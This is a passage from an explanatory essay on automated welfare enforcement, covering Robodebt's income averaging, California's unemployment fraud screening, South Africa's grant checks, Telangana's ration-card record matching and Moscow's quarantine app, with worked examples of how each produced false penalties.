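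The online version started with a limited release in July 2016. The department opened it fully in September and was soon sending 20,000 letters a week, as many as the cases its officers had investigated in a year. In this phase, software calculated the debts and notified people without meaningful human intervention. By 27 January 2017, the department had used averages to raise debts against 99,404 people, 76% of those who had been through the online process, which was if anything a worse result than the pilot had suggested.

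The Parliament of Australia's *Data matching* dates the end of the employer checks to November 2016. That is probably when most people first saw the change, since the manual version had already raised debts without the employers' figures in 2015.

After heavy public criticism, the department paused the online system in January 2017 to make improvements, and resumed it after the Ombudsman reported in April. So many people had trouble with the website that the department then hired many temporary workers to handle enquiries. It also introduced a manual check in response to errors its own employees had reported.

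These changes brought staff back into the process but did not restore the job that officers had done before. A long-serving Centrelink worker had told a journalist about the problems, and a summary of the allegations went to the responsible minister in January 2017. It included the claim that officers were "not allowed to check the results" against evidence that the person or their employer had already provided. The commission took the new manual check as a sign that some of the staff's complaints were valid. But the department kept averaging income in both later versions when it could not explain a gap. It stopped raising debts solely from averaged tax data in November 2019.

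### The formula

The calculation has three steps. The software first turned the tax record into an assumed income for each fortnight:

> assumed fortnightly income = income in the tax record ÷ number of fortnights in the period

If the employer had given the whole financial year as the period, the divisor was 26. The software then applied the benefit's income test to the result. A simple income test lets people earn a certain amount, the free area, without losing any benefit, and then reduces the payment by a fixed share of anything above it:

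> benefit due = full rate − reduction rate × (income − free area)

The benefit due can't fall below zero, and it isn't reduced if the income is within the free area. Finally, the software compared the benefit due on the assumed income with the benefit the department had paid on the declared income. If the department had paid more, the software counted the difference as an overpayment, and the debt was the sum of these overpayments.

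Suppose a warehouse worker earns A$2,000 a fortnight from July to December. He then loses his job and claims benefit from January to June, correctly declaring that he has no income. Each half of the year has 13 fortnights, and the free area is A$100 with a 50% reduction above it. (Real income tests are more complicated, but the error arises in the same way.)

The tax record shows A$26,000 for the year. The software divides this by 26 and assigns A$1,000 to every fortnight, including the 13 in which he earned nothing. Since A$900 of that is above the free area, it calculates that his benefit should have been A$450 lower in each of those 13 fortnights. This produces a debt of A$5,850, although he owes nothing.

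Averaging also understates his income in the first half of the year, giving A$1,000 a fortnight when he earned A$2,000. But he was not claiming benefits then, so this error does not offset the first.

A colleague with the same job and dates might have claimed benefit while he was working, declared no earnings, and stopped claiming when the job ended. His tax record would also show A$26,000, which averages A$1,000 a fortnight, so he too would get a debt of A$5,850. But he was entitled to nothing, and if the full benefit is A$500 a fortnight, he really owes A$6,500. Averaging therefore gives an honest man who owes nothing the same bill as a dishonest man who owes more, although an officer with the payroll records could have told them apart in minutes.

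### Who was most exposed

The table applies the same rules, with a full benefit of A$500 a fortnight, to several invented cases.

| Earnings during the year | Benefit claim | Debt from averaging | True debt |
|---|---|---|---|
| A$2,000 a fortnight for 13 fortnights, then nothing | Claims after the job ends, declares correctly | A$5,850 | Nil |
| A$2,000 a fortnight for 13 fortnights, then nothing | Claims during the job, declares nothing | A$5,850 | A$6,500 |
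| A$5,200 in one fortnight, nothing in the other 25 | Claims all year, declares correctly | A$1,250 | Nil |
| A$2,600 in one fortnight, nothing in the other 25 | Claims all year, declares correctly | Nil | Nil |
| A$200 every fortnight | Claims all year, declares correctly | Nil | Nil |

People who claimed benefits for only part of a year were most at risk of a false debt, because averaging spread the wages they earned in other months over the months when they claimed. Peter Whiteford, who wrote a report on averaging for the royal commission, writes on Austaxpolicy that students were especially exposed because the academic year and the tax year do not coincide. The tax year runs from July to June, so a student who finishes a course in November and starts a full-time job in January does both in the same tax year. Higher pay in that first job produces a larger false debt for the months of study.

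A single high-earning fortnight causes a smaller error. The person in the third row earned too much in that fortnight to get any benefit, and correctly received none. Averaging moves most of the A$5,200 into the other 25 fortnights, where it exceeds the free area by A$100 and produces an apparent overpayment of A$50 in each. Even if the department credited her with the benefit that the averaged figures would have entitled her to in the high-earning fortnight, she would still appear to owe A$800. Someone who does a few weeks of seasonal work, or receives a large overtime payment, could be in this position.

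Averaging does no harm if the person earned the same amount in every fortnight of the period, or if the average stays inside the free area, as in the fourth row. It would not have produced a debt for the warehouse worker if his employer had reported the exact dates of the job, because A$26,000 divided by 13 fortnights is the A$2,000 he earned in each, and the remaining fortnights stay at zero.

Averaging can also be harmless when income varies. A cleaner who claims all year and earns A$300 one fortnight and A$700 the next has an average of A$500. Using that average makes the benefit she was paid look A$100 too high in the first fortnight and A$100 too low in the second. These errors cancel out if the department counts both. They no longer cancel out if her earnings in some fortnights fall within the free area or are high enough to reduce her benefit to zero.

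A discrepancy based on average earnings is informative only if the person's earnings are known to have been steady. In 2021 the Federal Court of Australia used much the same condition to declare when an averaged debt was invalid. But steady earners were the least likely to need a benefit that changes from fortnight to fortnight, and the department applied the formula to people whose work was often casual or intermittent.

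### The letter and the website

The letter told people that their records differed from the tax office's and asked them to go online. It included phrases such as "You need to tell us", but unlike the letters used in earlier investigations, it was not a formal notice under social security law. A current recipient who ignored a formal notice could lose their payment, and a former recipient could in theory go to prison for up to 12 months. Nobody was legally required to answer the Robodebt letter, but if they didn't, the department would apply the tax data. Meers and colleagues found that neither the letter nor the website clearly explained that this meant averaging, or that it could affect the size of the debt.

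The letters gave no phone number for the compliance team. Staff had deliberately left it out, drawing on research into how people respond to official letters, so that recipients would use the website. Compliance officers had instructions to send callers there too. The expected savings depended on keeping calls short or avoiding them.

The website showed people an employer's name, a total and a period. Many confirmed them because the total was correct. Nobody warned them that the department would then divide the total over the whole period, often the full financial year, even if they had worked for only part of it. In the invented example, the warehouse worker could check the A$26,000 against his tax return, truthfully confirm it and still receive the A$5,850 debt. People who answered carelessly or didn't answer at all got the same result.

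He would have had to enter his earnings fortnight by fortnight to avoid the debt. Reviews went back as far as six financial years, but the department's website, at least when the scheme began, advised people to keep payslips for six months. Some employers had closed and others were unhelpful. Some people did not want to contact a former boss they had fallen out with, or to reveal that they had claimed benefits. Recipients could only ask for their records, whereas a compliance officer could use legal powers to get them from an uncooperative employer.

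The department also ran other online services that relied on people to enter their own figures. Meers and colleagues compare Robodebt with the online tax return, which asks about the previous year, and with Centrelink's own service for reporting the last fortnight's earnings. Users of those services know in advance they will need their records, and most are in regular contact with the agency. Many people who were sent Robodebt letters had left the benefit system years earlier. The letters went to the last postal address on file or to an account on myGov, the government's online portal, which former recipients had little reason to check.

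The website also had faults. The department had not tested the screens with users before the launch, and planned to do so in 2017. The system sometimes deleted earnings that a person had already declared. If an employer's name differed between the two databases, the system could count the same wages twice. It also treated some allowances wrongly and broke down from time to time. Compliance officers had trouble with it as well.

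These faults made the results worse, but the main problem was that the department claimed debts it had not checked and left recipients to disprove them. Better letters might have persuaded more people to answer, but even a flawless website would have produced a false debt for anyone who couldn't find their payslips.

### The recovery fee and the debt collectors

The department added a 10% recovery fee to many debts. In the example, the fee would raise the A$5,850 debt to A$6,435. Before Robodebt, an officer could charge the fee after concluding that the person had, without a reasonable excuse, refused or failed to provide information, or knowingly or recklessly failed to declare income. Under the original online system, people could avoid the fee by ticking a box to say that personal factors had affected their ability to declare their income, but anyone who had never received the letter had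 no opportunity to do so.

The royal commission found no evidence that anyone had considered the legal grounds for charging the fee in this way. Later internal advice seems to have assumed that if averaging produced a debt, the person must have failed to report a change in income. This meant inferring an overpayment from the average and then inferring a failure to report from that overpayment, and both inferences were doubtful.

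The debt notice did not show how the department had calculated the debt, which made it hard to dispute. People still on benefit had 28 days to agree a repayment plan, after which the department automatically took money from their payments. Former recipients had to arrange repayments, and if they did not respond, the department could pass the debt to a private collection agency. Some learned of their debt only when a collector contacted them.

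The department also used garnishee notices, which order a third party such as a bank or the tax office to hand over a debtor's money. It generated the vast majority of these automatically, so a case could go from the first data match to the loss of a tax refund without any official making a decision. The department could also threaten to stop debtors from leaving Australia, and people told the commission that this threat affected how they responded to the debt. Private collectors had incentives to mention the government's enforcement powers, according to Community Legal Centres Australia's *Robodebt Royal Commission report unravels systemic injustice, requiring urgent reform*.

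Some recipients had a marker on their file showing they were vulnerable, which was supposed to exclude them from the scheme or get them more help. Staff applied the markers inconsistently, and many lapsed. The department also had no recent contact with former recipients. A human check before collection could have revealed that a person was ill, homeless or impossible to reach.

### The harm to people

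The debts fell on people with little money to spare. Some borrowed, used credit cards or drew on their retirement savings to repay them, according to the commission's findings, reported in Information Age's *Crude and cruel shameful robodebt findings laid bare*. Others paid money they did not owe because they lacked the evidence or strength to dispute the debts. People who successfully disputed their debts still lost time and worried about them.

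The commission also heard from the mothers of young men who died by suicide after the department raised debts against them, as the Blavatnik School of Government's *Australia's Robodebt scheme* recounts. The commission was confident that there were other such deaths. The scheme's part in them can't be reduced to a single number, because a debt is rarely the only pressure on a person. But the connection was strong enough that the government agreed, in a settlement the Federal Court approved in 2026, to compensate certain people who became mentally ill after someone close to them died, if a Robodebt had materially contributed to the death.

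The department may have reviewed individual cases after a death. But according to the commission, neither department reviewed the wider problem of unlawful, inaccurate or unfair debts in response to these deaths.

The Royal Australian and New Zealand College of Psychiatrists warned that being labelled a welfare cheat could itself lead to trauma, anxiety and distress. Refunds came years later, but they could not undo the time people had spent believing that the government considered them dishonest, or doubting their own records.

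### How many people and how much money

The most reliable figures for the money also come from the class action, in which the Federal Court of Australia put the unlawful debts at A$1.763 billion or more. The government recovered about A$751 million of this and never collected the rest. On average, it claimed roughly A$4,070 from each of the 433,000 people with debts based on averaged income, and recovered roughly A$1,970 from each of the 381,000 who paid.

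The royal commission's overview gives slightly different sums, with A$746 million refunded and debts worth A$1.751 billion cancelled. The second figure almost certainly includes debts that people had already repaid, because the two add up to almost A$2.5 billion, far more than the court's total for all the debts. A Senate committee's final report, *Accountability and justice*, lists A$1.73 billion in debts and almost A$752 million in repayments. These small differences may only reflect when each body took its figures.

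Sources differ more on the number of people. Information Age reports that 526,000 people received debt notices, and Eureka Street's *Robodebt anatomy of a scandal* uses the same figure, which would account for the Prime Minister's "more than 500,000 victims". This figure lies between the 433,000 people with averaged debts and the 648,000 members of the class action, so it may include people whose debts the department eventually worked out from payslips. Field, in *What you need to know about the Robodebt report*, reports more than 400,000 debts, which is close to the court's count of people, though one person could have several debts.

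The evidence does not support Eureka Street's claim that the government asked all 526,000 people to repay money they did not owe. The court's figures cover debts that the government had no lawful basis to claim, whether or not the amounts were too high. In some cases, the department later recalculated an averaged debt using other evidence and found that the person owed at least as much as it had taken. The 2026 settlement has a separate category for these cases.

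Nobody knows how many of the 433,000 people owed nothing, because Australia cancelled the debts without reviewing each case. Michigan reopened its files one by one and could publish an error rate. Australia decided in 2020 to cancel every debt based wholly or partly on averaging and to refund what people had paid, which was quicker and fairer to people who had lost their records. The department used averages in 76% of online cases, but this figure can't be used as an error rate because it only measures how often the department lacked real fortnightly earnings.

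The scheme was also meant to raise A$1.7 billion but instead cost the government A$565.2 million, according to Eureka Street. Some of the loss came from hiring staff to help people use a website that was meant to replace staff. Some of the genuine debts the scheme recovered were smaller than the cost of collecting them once people had produced their payslips, though the commission noted that nobody knows how many.

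## Payments stopped by database matches: California, South Africa and Telangana

California's unemployment agency, South Africa's grant agency and the government of the Indian state of Telangana checked people against outside databases and stopped or refused payments based on the results, without waiting for a reply. Michigan and Australia had at least written to people before taking their money, though many of the letters never reached them.

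A match in such a database may suggest that someone has a car, earns a wage or is in prison. A failed match can also stop payments, for instance if the name on a claim differs slightly from the name on a driving licence. Even an accurate record can mislead if it describes somebody else or shows money that isn't income.

### California: 1.1 million claims stopped at once

In 2020, the Employment Development Department, California's unemployment agency, received an average of 500,000 claims a week in the first two months of the pandemic, compared with about 40,000 in normal times. Criminals were also exploiting a new federal benefit for self-employed people, whose earnings the department couldn't check against employers' payrolls. Applicants could backdate their claims, so a first fraudulent payment could reach several thousand dollars.

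By October the department had stopped backdating claims automatically and had added ID.me, a private service that compares a photo or video of the claimant with their identity documents. In December it hired Pondera, a fraud-detection firm owned by Thomson Reuters, to check the claims it had accepted before these changes.

Pondera screened nearly 10 million claims, according to the Legislative Analyst's Office's *Improving California's Unemployment Insurance Program* (2022). The department stopped payment on 1.1 million of them, about one in nine, without telling the claimants beforehand. Claimants had to prove their identity through ID.me, or the department would permanently close their accounts. The 600,000 whose claims were legitimate went several weeks without benefits. At the state's average benefit of about $330 a week, a claimant would go without about $1,320 over four weeks.

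So at most 45% of the flags were correct. The Legislative Analyst's Office dates the payment stop to December 2020 in one part of its budget analysis and to January 2021 in another, so it probably happened around the turn of the year.

Pondera's screen also flagged many more claims than the department stopped. TPG Online Daily reported that the Governor's Office of Emergency Services put the total at 3.5 million, about 1.9 million of which the department had already disqualified. The remaining 1.6 million is close to the 1.4 million suspensions the department announced in January.

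### What went into the fraud score

Public accounts only outline the signals behind the scores. The Employment Development Department told the California State Auditor that Thomson Reuters would compare its data with "industry-standards fraud measures". A later report by the department says the tool checks new claims for signals such as the mailing address and whether the claimant is in a county or federal jail. Industry Insider describes a related product, already in use in California, that adds Social Security numbers, company filings and other records from public and commercial sources.

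A shared address can help identify fraud, but it can also mislead. Forty claims from one flat may well come from a fraud ring, but four from one house may come from a family who all worked in restaurants that closed. An official could tell these cases apart by checking wage records, at least for claimants who had been employees.

There is no published evidence that staff opened any of the 1.1 million files before the payments stopped. The department had some excuse, because at the start of the pandemic its staff could process about 2,000 claims a day by hand. At that rate, the flagged claims would have taken 550 days. Staff checks were not very good either. A team the governor appointed to examine the backlog found that staff uncovered one fraudulent claim for every 500 they picked out for closer review. The software almost certainly did better, although it screened a different set of claims.

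A warning would have needed far fewer staff. The Legislative Analyst's Office suggested giving people 30 days to prove their identity before stopping their payments. If all the other 500,000 claims were fraudulent and still drawing $330 a week, another 30 days of payments would have cost about $700 million, before any federal supplements. But many of the suspected claims had already used up their benefits, so the real cost would have been lower. The department could have reduced it further by giving shorter notice or stopping only the claims with the worst scores.

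### The $60 billion claim

The department said that new screening and security measures introduced in the autumn had prevented up to $60 billion in fraudulent payments, the Pacific Coast Business Times reported. Thomson Reuters gave the same figure but credited Pondera's technology, according to Government Technology. The two accounts can't both be entirely right, since ID.me and the end of automatic backdating must have stopped a good part of the fraud. The figure is also more than half of the $114 billion the department had paid out by mid-January 2021, and outsiders have no way to verify it because the payments were never made.

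The department estimated that $1.3 billion of fraud did occur in the regular state programme, and another $18.7 billion in the temporary federal ones. To reach the state figure, it counted a claim as fraudulent if the worker had not confirmed their identity when asked. Its evidence for the crackdown therefore included claims from people who had found a job or had given up after failing to upload a document. The Legislative Analyst's Office thought the true figure for the state programme might be as low as $100 million.

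### Failed matches and unopened mail

Besides the 1.1 million suspensions, the department told Bank of America to freeze 344,000 debit cards on which claimants received their benefits. The California State Auditor found that the department had no plan for unfreezing the cards of legitimate claimants and did not fully know which accounts were frozen.

A much larger group lost benefits because a record failed to match. The department compares each new claim with federal Social Security records and the state's driving licence records. A claimant who gives a middle initial when the licence has the full middle name can fail this comparison. The department then posts a request for documents, and staff disqualify the claim if the documents don't arrive in time. During the pandemic, the department disqualified 3.4 million claims for missing paperwork, almost all over identity documents.

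Many of those documents may have been in the department's offices. The governor's team estimated that each field office had 450 pounds of unopened mail, and fewer than 1% of callers got through to an employee. About 200,000 people appealed, and the appeals board overturned the decision in 78% of cases. These disqualifications were on three times the scale of the Pondera suspensions. Staff took part in them, but their review was nominal because the mail was unopened.

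The legislature didn't know the full number of workers the department had found ineligible. It had ordered weekly reports of that number, but the department later explained that its total of 705,000 disqualifications and denials up to June 2021 left out people who had broken only its procedural rules.

### South Africa: deposits treated as income

South Africa's Social Relief of Distress grant is for working-age adults with little or no income. It began at R350 a month in 2020 and later rose to R370. The South African Social Security Agency checks every applicant again each month, so someone approved in March may not be paid in April.

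The agency checks applicants against government records of tax, unemployment insurance, student aid, public salaries and other grants. These records are often out of date. If an employer is slow to report that a job has ended, the worker can still appear employed when she applies, and the computer refuses the grant because of a wage she no longer gets.

Another check compares the money that came into a person's bank account during the month with a limit, which has been R624 since 2022. The total includes every deposit, whatever it was for. Suppose a woman with no job borrows R700 from her brother to travel to a funeral. The loan puts her over the limit and she loses the R370 grant, even though she has to pay her brother back.

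A gift has the same effect for a slightly different reason. The grant's regulations counted financial support as well as earnings, so if the brother had given her the money, the computer would have applied the rule correctly. Even if the data are accurate and the refusal follows the rules, she can still have nothing to live on the next week. The bank check resembles Robodebt, which also produced wrong conclusions from accurate totals.

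A monthly limit covers too short a period, the opposite weakness to Australia's averaging. A man whose cousin sends him R400 a month stays under R624 and keeps his grant. If the cousin sends R1,200 every third month instead, he gets the same amount from the cousin over the year but loses four grant payments, totalling R1,480. The check also misses income that never reaches a bank. A builder who earns R2,000 a month in cash can pass, while a neighbour who lets a friend use her account to receive R700 is refused.

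No official reviews individual cases before the monthly result. A person can appeal to a tribunal, but under the 2022 regulations, some of which the High Court later held invalid, the tribunal considered only the information the agency already had. Appellants in Michigan could present new facts. The woman in the example could not submit a letter from her brother saying that the R700 was a loan, so the tribunal was likely to reach the same answer from the same bank total.

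The government defended the checks as a way to keep limited money for people who had no other support. This is a serious argument, because more than 17 million people apply and no agency could interview them all every month. It supports a quick computer check at the start, but it doesn't explain why people who have been refused can't show what a deposit was for. The agency's published totals of applicants and beneficiaries don't measure how much fraud was prevented, because they don't separate people who lied from people who didn't qualify.

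### Telangana: another man's car

Bismillah Bee, a 67-year-old widow, peels garlic for a living and shares three rooms in Hyderabad with 12 relatives. Her family used to get up to 12 kilograms of rice at one rupee a kilogram, when the market price was about 40 rupees. The state cancelled their ration card in 2016 and refused her a new one in 2021, saying the family had a car. Her husband, Syed Ali, was a rickshaw puller. Reporters found that the car belonged to a different man, Syed Hyder Ali (Pulitzer Center, *How an Algorithm Denied Food to Thousands of Poor in India's Telangana*, 2024).

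The state had used Samagra Vedika, a system that combines up to 30 government databases into one profile of each resident, to join the two men's records. A company called Posidex Technologies built it in 2016 for the Hyderabad police. The state began testing it on food rations the same year and had extended it to most of its welfare schemes by 2018.

A family qualifies for a card that entitles it to subsidised grain if its income is under 150,000 rupees a year in the countryside or 200,000 in a city. Nobody in the family may own a four-wheeled vehicle, hold a regular job or run a business such as a shop. These rules are fixed, and Samagra Vedika uses machine learning for the narrower task of deciding whether two records belong to the same person.

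That task is hard because the databases have no common identifier. They all contain names and addresses, and some also contain a date of birth, a phone number or the father's name. Clerks in different offices spell the names and addresses differently. Amnesty International (2024) explains the usual method, called entity resolution, although Posidex has not published its own design.

The software first cleans the data and sorts similar records into groups, because the state's more than 380 million records make about 72 quadrillion possible pairs, too many to compare. It then scores each remaining pair on how alike the two records are. It treats pairs that score above a threshold as the same person, and finally gathers all of that person's records into one profile.

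The table shows the effect of moving the threshold. The scores are invented, on a scale from 0 to 1.

| Pair of records | Same person? | Score | Threshold of 0.75 | Threshold of 0.90 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| N Radha Murali Krishna and N Radha Muralee Krishna, same address | Yes | 0.95 | Joined | Joined |
| Syed Ali and Syed Hyder Ali, same city | No | 0.84 | Joined by mistake | Kept apart |
| A car owner under his initials at an old address, and under his full name at a new one | Yes | 0.80 | Joined | Missed |

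With the higher threshold, Bee would get her rice, but the real car owner would keep a card he isn't entitled to. The lower threshold would cancel both their cards. No threshold gets all three pairs right, because the records of the two men who merely have similar names match more closely than the two records of the man who moved house. SQ Masood, the activist who took the state to court, told The Siasat Daily that the system treats two people with the same name in the same neighbourhood as one person.

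Amnesty International argues that the state has a reason to choose a low threshold. The state paid for the system to find ineligible people, and its presentation to the World Bank put savings first and mentioned false accusations much later. The argument is plausible, but it is an inference, because no outsider has seen the threshold.

Because one member's record can flag a whole family's card, larger families are more likely to be flagged by mistake. If the system wrongly attaches a disqualifying record to one person in a hundred, and the mistakes are independent, a card for five people has about a 5% chance of a false flag and a card for 13 has about a 12% chance. Large, poor households also need the grain most.

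### The state's error rate

The state has said that it attaches a vehicle or house to the wrong person in fewer than 5% of cases, and that it has corrected most of these mistakes, but it didn't define a case. If a case is a flag, up to one flag in 20 was false. If a case is a family checked, there could have been up to 450,000 false flags, since Deccan Chronicle's *Telangana* reported that the state had about 9 million cards in December 2023.

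Outsiders have been unable to settle this. The state refused to release the source code because, it said, the company had rights over it. Amnesty International planned to test EntityMatch, the general product on which Samagra Vedika is based, with made-up records to see which ones it matched. After a year's work, it dropped the plan because access to the software cost too much.

### What officials did before cancelling a card

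Officials had to look up Samagra Vedika's result for each new application before making their own decision. They could overrule it only by giving reasons and evidence, whereas accepting it took no effort. CSG had proposed the same arrangement in Michigan. On paper, the rules still provided for real human review, because they required a physical check of applicants.

It evidently didn't work for Bee, who said that nobody visited her home. With a charity's help, she found the car's registration number and traced the true owner. Officials then agreed that the system had made a mistake but rejected her again, saying that the family's income was too high. The reporters found that it wasn't. Maher Bee, another applicant in Hyderabad, was refused over a car although polio had left her husband unable to drive. In the documented cases, at least, officials had only a nominal role.

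The state cancelled existing cards without giving holders a hearing, and some learned of the cancellation at the shop. Ali Bin Hussain told The Caravan that in 2019 a fingerprint reader failed to recognise anyone in his family of six. After several more attempts, the shopkeeper told them that their card no longer existed.

Some cancellations followed a human check. The Hindu reported that officials in Hyderabad went door to door, then deactivated 63,932 cards and removed about 230,000 names. Etemaad Daily put the city's cancellations at nearly 100,000, including cards held by 10,000 government officials and staff, who should not have had them. These visits probably took place before Samagra Vedika came into use, because they dealt with the white cards that the new state was replacing. The officials also relied on Aadhaar, India's biometric identity number, so it isn't clear how often a visit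 led to a cancellation. Still, Telangana is a mixed case, because officials checked some cards but many others have no human check on record.

### How many cards Samagra Vedika cancelled

The state told the Telangana High Court in 2020 that it had cancelled 1,861,171 cards since 2014. It described most of them as "bogus" or "duplicate", and found many of these by comparing card holders' Aadhaar numbers. This kind of matching is used to find people with two cards, and has little to do with cars or land. Some of the cancellations were also made before Samagra Vedika began in 2016.

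The South First's *Telangana employs same tech to issue new ration cards* (2024) attributes 2 million deleted cards to the system. That total is almost exactly the sum of the cancelled cards and 142,086 rejected applications, so it includes people who never had a card and cards that the state cancelled for other reasons. Deccan Herald reported 2.1 million, which doesn't match any of the state's figures.

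The number of cards in use does not match the reported cancellations. A minister in the government that took office in December 2023 said that there were 8.97 million cards in 2014 and that his predecessors had added only about 49,000. Subtracting the cancellations should leave about 7.2 million, yet the new government inherited nearly 9 million. Either the 2014 total already left out most of the cards that the state later reported as cancelled, or the state replaced far more of them than the minister's figure implies. These totals don't show how many households lost their grain because of a false match.

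### The court-ordered field checks

The High Court dismissed Masood's case because the pandemic lockdown was over, and the case then went to India's Supreme Court. In *S Q Masood vs State Of Telangana* (2022), two judges ordered the state to carry out field checks on all the cards it had cancelled under a 2016 central government directive. They also asked the state's most senior official to explain what field checks, if any, it had made before cancelling them. The News Minute reported that the state had used 17 parameters to choose the cards.

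By July 2022 the state had received 491,899 applications for a new check, equal to about a quarter of the cards it had cancelled. It had processed 205,734 of them and approved 15,471, or 7.5%. At the state's average of about three people per card, these approvals restored grain to roughly 48,000 people. The other 286,165 applications were still pending.

The Pulitzer Center takes the result to mean that at least 7.5% of the cards had been wrongly cancelled, but the evidence is too weak to establish that. People who applied presumably had more reason than others to think they were eligible, and those who didn't apply included holders of genuine duplicates. Some successful applicants may also have become poor enough to qualify only after losing their cards. But a refusal in 2022 doesn't prove that the cancellation was right. The family might have earned more by then, or officials might have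 found a new reason to refuse them when the original one proved wrong, as happened to Bee. It is also unclear whether the field checkers consulted Samagra Vedika again.

For the same reasons, the 7.5% can't be used to confirm or refute the state's claim of an error rate below 5%. That claim covers only wrongly attached vehicles and houses, while the field checks covered cards cancelled for any reason. The checks do show that more than 15,000 families qualified for food when an official looked at their cases, up to six years after the state had cut them off.

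The state has never accepted that the system was at fault. It first described all the cancelled cards as fraudulent and said removing them had saved large sums. Posidex claims its software can save a state several billion rupees a year. Jayesh Ranjan, the head of the state's information technology department, told the reporters that officials' discretion under the old system had led to corruption. He also said departments had tested Samagra Vedika on samples and found it very accurate. Corruption in ration schemes is a real problem, and a local official with sole power over a card can demand a bribe for it. But the state has not published the tests, and its savings include whatever it no longer spends on families like Bee's.

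Even a win in court could make little difference. In November 2023 the High Court found Maher Bee eligible for a card whenever the state next issued them. Two months later the state was inviting applications and using Samagra Vedika to assess them.

Telangana has taken more care over at least one group of deletions. The central government had listed as suspicious anyone who had not collected rations for six months, and the state checked on the ground before acting on the list, according to Hyderabad News Hunt's *76,842 ration cards to be cancelled after ground-level verification*. It took about six months to identify 76,842 names for removal. At that rate, checking the 1.86 million cancelled cards would have taken about 12 years, so checking every card would have required many more inspectors or far fewer flags.

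## Penalties for a missing response: Moscow, Australian job seekers and New Zealand

Telangana cut off families because of information in their files, even if it described someone else. Moscow's quarantine app, Australia's rules for job seekers and New Zealand's annual benefit checks penalised people for missing information. If a selfie, an attendance record or a form had not arrived by the deadline, the software counted this as a breach. Michigan's default findings worked the same way, but only after the software had found a mismatch in someone's wages, which was not required in Moscow, Australia or New Zealand.

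A missing response is good evidence of wrongdoing only if people who break the rule are much more likely to miss a response than people who follow it, and often they aren't. Someone may fail to send a selfie because they have gone out, but also because they are asleep or their phone has crashed. And if a form is still in a pile at the agency's office, the software has no record of it, just as if nobody had sent it.

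Frequent requests make it more likely that someone who follows the rules will be fined. Suppose an app asks for two selfies a day during a two-week quarantine, and a woman who never leaves home misses one request in 50 because of sleep or a bad connection. If every miss brings a fine, she has about a 43% chance of being fined at least once over the 28 requests.

### Moscow's quarantine app

At the end of March 2020, Moscow released Social Monitoring, an app meant to keep people with Covid-19 at home. The city withdrew it almost at once for changes and brought it back in April. On 21 April the mayor extended the two-week quarantine to anyone with symptoms of a respiratory disease, including children, and to everyone who lived with them. According to Human Rights Watch's *Russia Intrusive Tracking App Wrongly Fines Muscovites* (2020), doctors had patients and their relatives sign a quarantine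 notice whose small print required them to install the app. The notice didn't explain how to use the app or what could lead to a fine. Anyone who refused to sign risked forced hospitalisation.

Euronews' *Coronavirus Russia's tracking app sparks fury after mistakenly fining users* (2020) reports that the app tracked the phone by GPS and requested selfies at random times. GPS can only locate the phone, which a person could leave at home, so the selfie was supposed to show that the owner was with it. Anyone who missed a request automatically got a fine of 4,000 roubles, about $56. Failing to install the app also brought a fine.

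Some requests came in the middle of the night, and users told Human Rights Watch that they woke up to a fine. One patient got worse after several days at home and called an ambulance. She fell asleep on the way to hospital and was fined for missing a request. Other people tried to take the picture, but the screen froze or the photo would not send. Privacy International's *Moscow quarantine enforcement app creates enforcement problems* also reports complaints that the app placed people's phones in the wrong location.

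Irina Karabulatova had not left her bed for more than a year because of a disability. When a doctor visited her about a sore throat and gave her the form, she asked why she needed an app to prove she was at home. The doctor said she probably didn't, but had to sign anyway. She tried several times to install the app, failed, and was fined.

The app could also penalise people for finishing their quarantine correctly. It stayed active until ten days after a clinic had certified that their sick leave was over, so they had to travel to the clinic to be certified with the app still running and risk a fine for the journey.

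By 20 May, 60,000 residents had installed the app and the city had issued 53,000 fines. That day Eduard Lysenko, the official in charge of the app, valued the fines at 216 million roubles, or $3.1 million, according to RFE/RL's *As Russia Lifts Lockdowns, Expanded Surveillance Network May Remain*. That equals 54,000 fines of 4,000 roubles, so it is probably the amount the city charged rather than what it collected. The Hill also reports nearly 54,000 fines, but roughly 70,000 users.

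The city fined fewer people than these totals suggest, because 30% of those fined had more than one fine. It fined at most about 40,800 people, a figure that assumes nobody had more than two.

Nobody has established how many of the fines were false, but Human Rights Watch estimated "hundreds, if not thousands". By the end of May people had filed more than 2,500 complaints and 200 lawsuits, according to The Mining Journal's *Virus-tracking app angers 1000s in Moscow with fines* (2020). The complaints amount to less than 5% of the fines. Most of the fines may have been fair, but false ones could also have gone unchallenged, because the people fined were ill or shut in at home and it's hard to prove that you were asleep at three in the morning. A lawyer named Solovyov said in Republic World's *Patients critical of Russia virus tracking app* that the city relied on flawed data from the app while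 the people it fined had to prove their innocence.

The head of Moscow's information technology department insisted that "no fines were issued by mistake". In late May the city nevertheless cancelled 468 fines, less than 1% of the total, because the app had asked for a selfie at night. Solovyov thought the authorities were withdrawing only the most scandalous fines, mostly for show. Russia's Presidential Human Rights Council urged the city to cancel all the fines, according to Inquirer Technology's *Virus-tracking app angers thousands in Moscow with fines*.

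The cancellations concerned a fault the city could have predicted. The app's designers chose when it sent requests, and the software recorded the time of each one, so they could have blocked requests at night with a single rule. Providing for a patient asleep in an ambulance is harder, because no setting in the app would have identified her.

Moscow had more than 150,000 confirmed cases by 20 May, and Human Rights Watch accepted that the city had good reason to keep infected people at home. Officials credited the app with helping to hold the city's death rate down to 3.8%. If that figure was the share of patients who died, the claim is weak, because a quarantine can reduce infections but has little effect on whether an infected person survives.

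The city issued roughly 1,700 fines a day, few enough for people to check. At five minutes a call, about 18 people in eight-hour shifts could have telephoned everyone before the fines took effect. A call would have given the woman in the ambulance a chance to explain, though calls wouldn't have shown where people were.

### How Australia suspends job seekers' payments

Australian job seekers have to complete tasks such as applying for jobs and attending appointments in return for their benefit. Since July 2018 the government has enforced these requirements through the Targeted Compliance Framework, a series of escalating penalties that runs on a mostly automated system. The Department of Employment and Workplace Relations (DEWR) is responsible for the policy, and Services Australia pays the benefits. About 70% of job seekers in the main programme deal with a provider, an outside organisation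 that the government pays to help them find work. The provider also records whether they have done their tasks.

The Commonwealth Ombudsman's *Automation in the Targeted Compliance Framework* (2025) explains how the penalties build up. A job seeker who misses a task without a valid reason gets a demerit. After three demerits the provider interviews the person, and after five Services Australia assesses whether they are capable of doing the tasks. If they are, they enter what the government calls the Penalty Zone, where the first failure costs them one week's benefit and the second costs two weeks'. A third cancels the payment, and the person must wait four weeks before applying again.

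Suspensions come much earlier and are far more common. Outside the Penalty Zone, a person who misses a task has five business days to give a valid reason or get back in touch before the payment stops. Inside it, the system suspends the payment immediately, and the person has to explain afterwards. The Commonwealth Ombudsman called this unfair in *Fairness in the Targeted Compliance Framework* (2025), the second of two reports. People in the Penalty Zone also have the most to lose, since they may be about to forfeit weeks of benefit and have to argue their case with no income.

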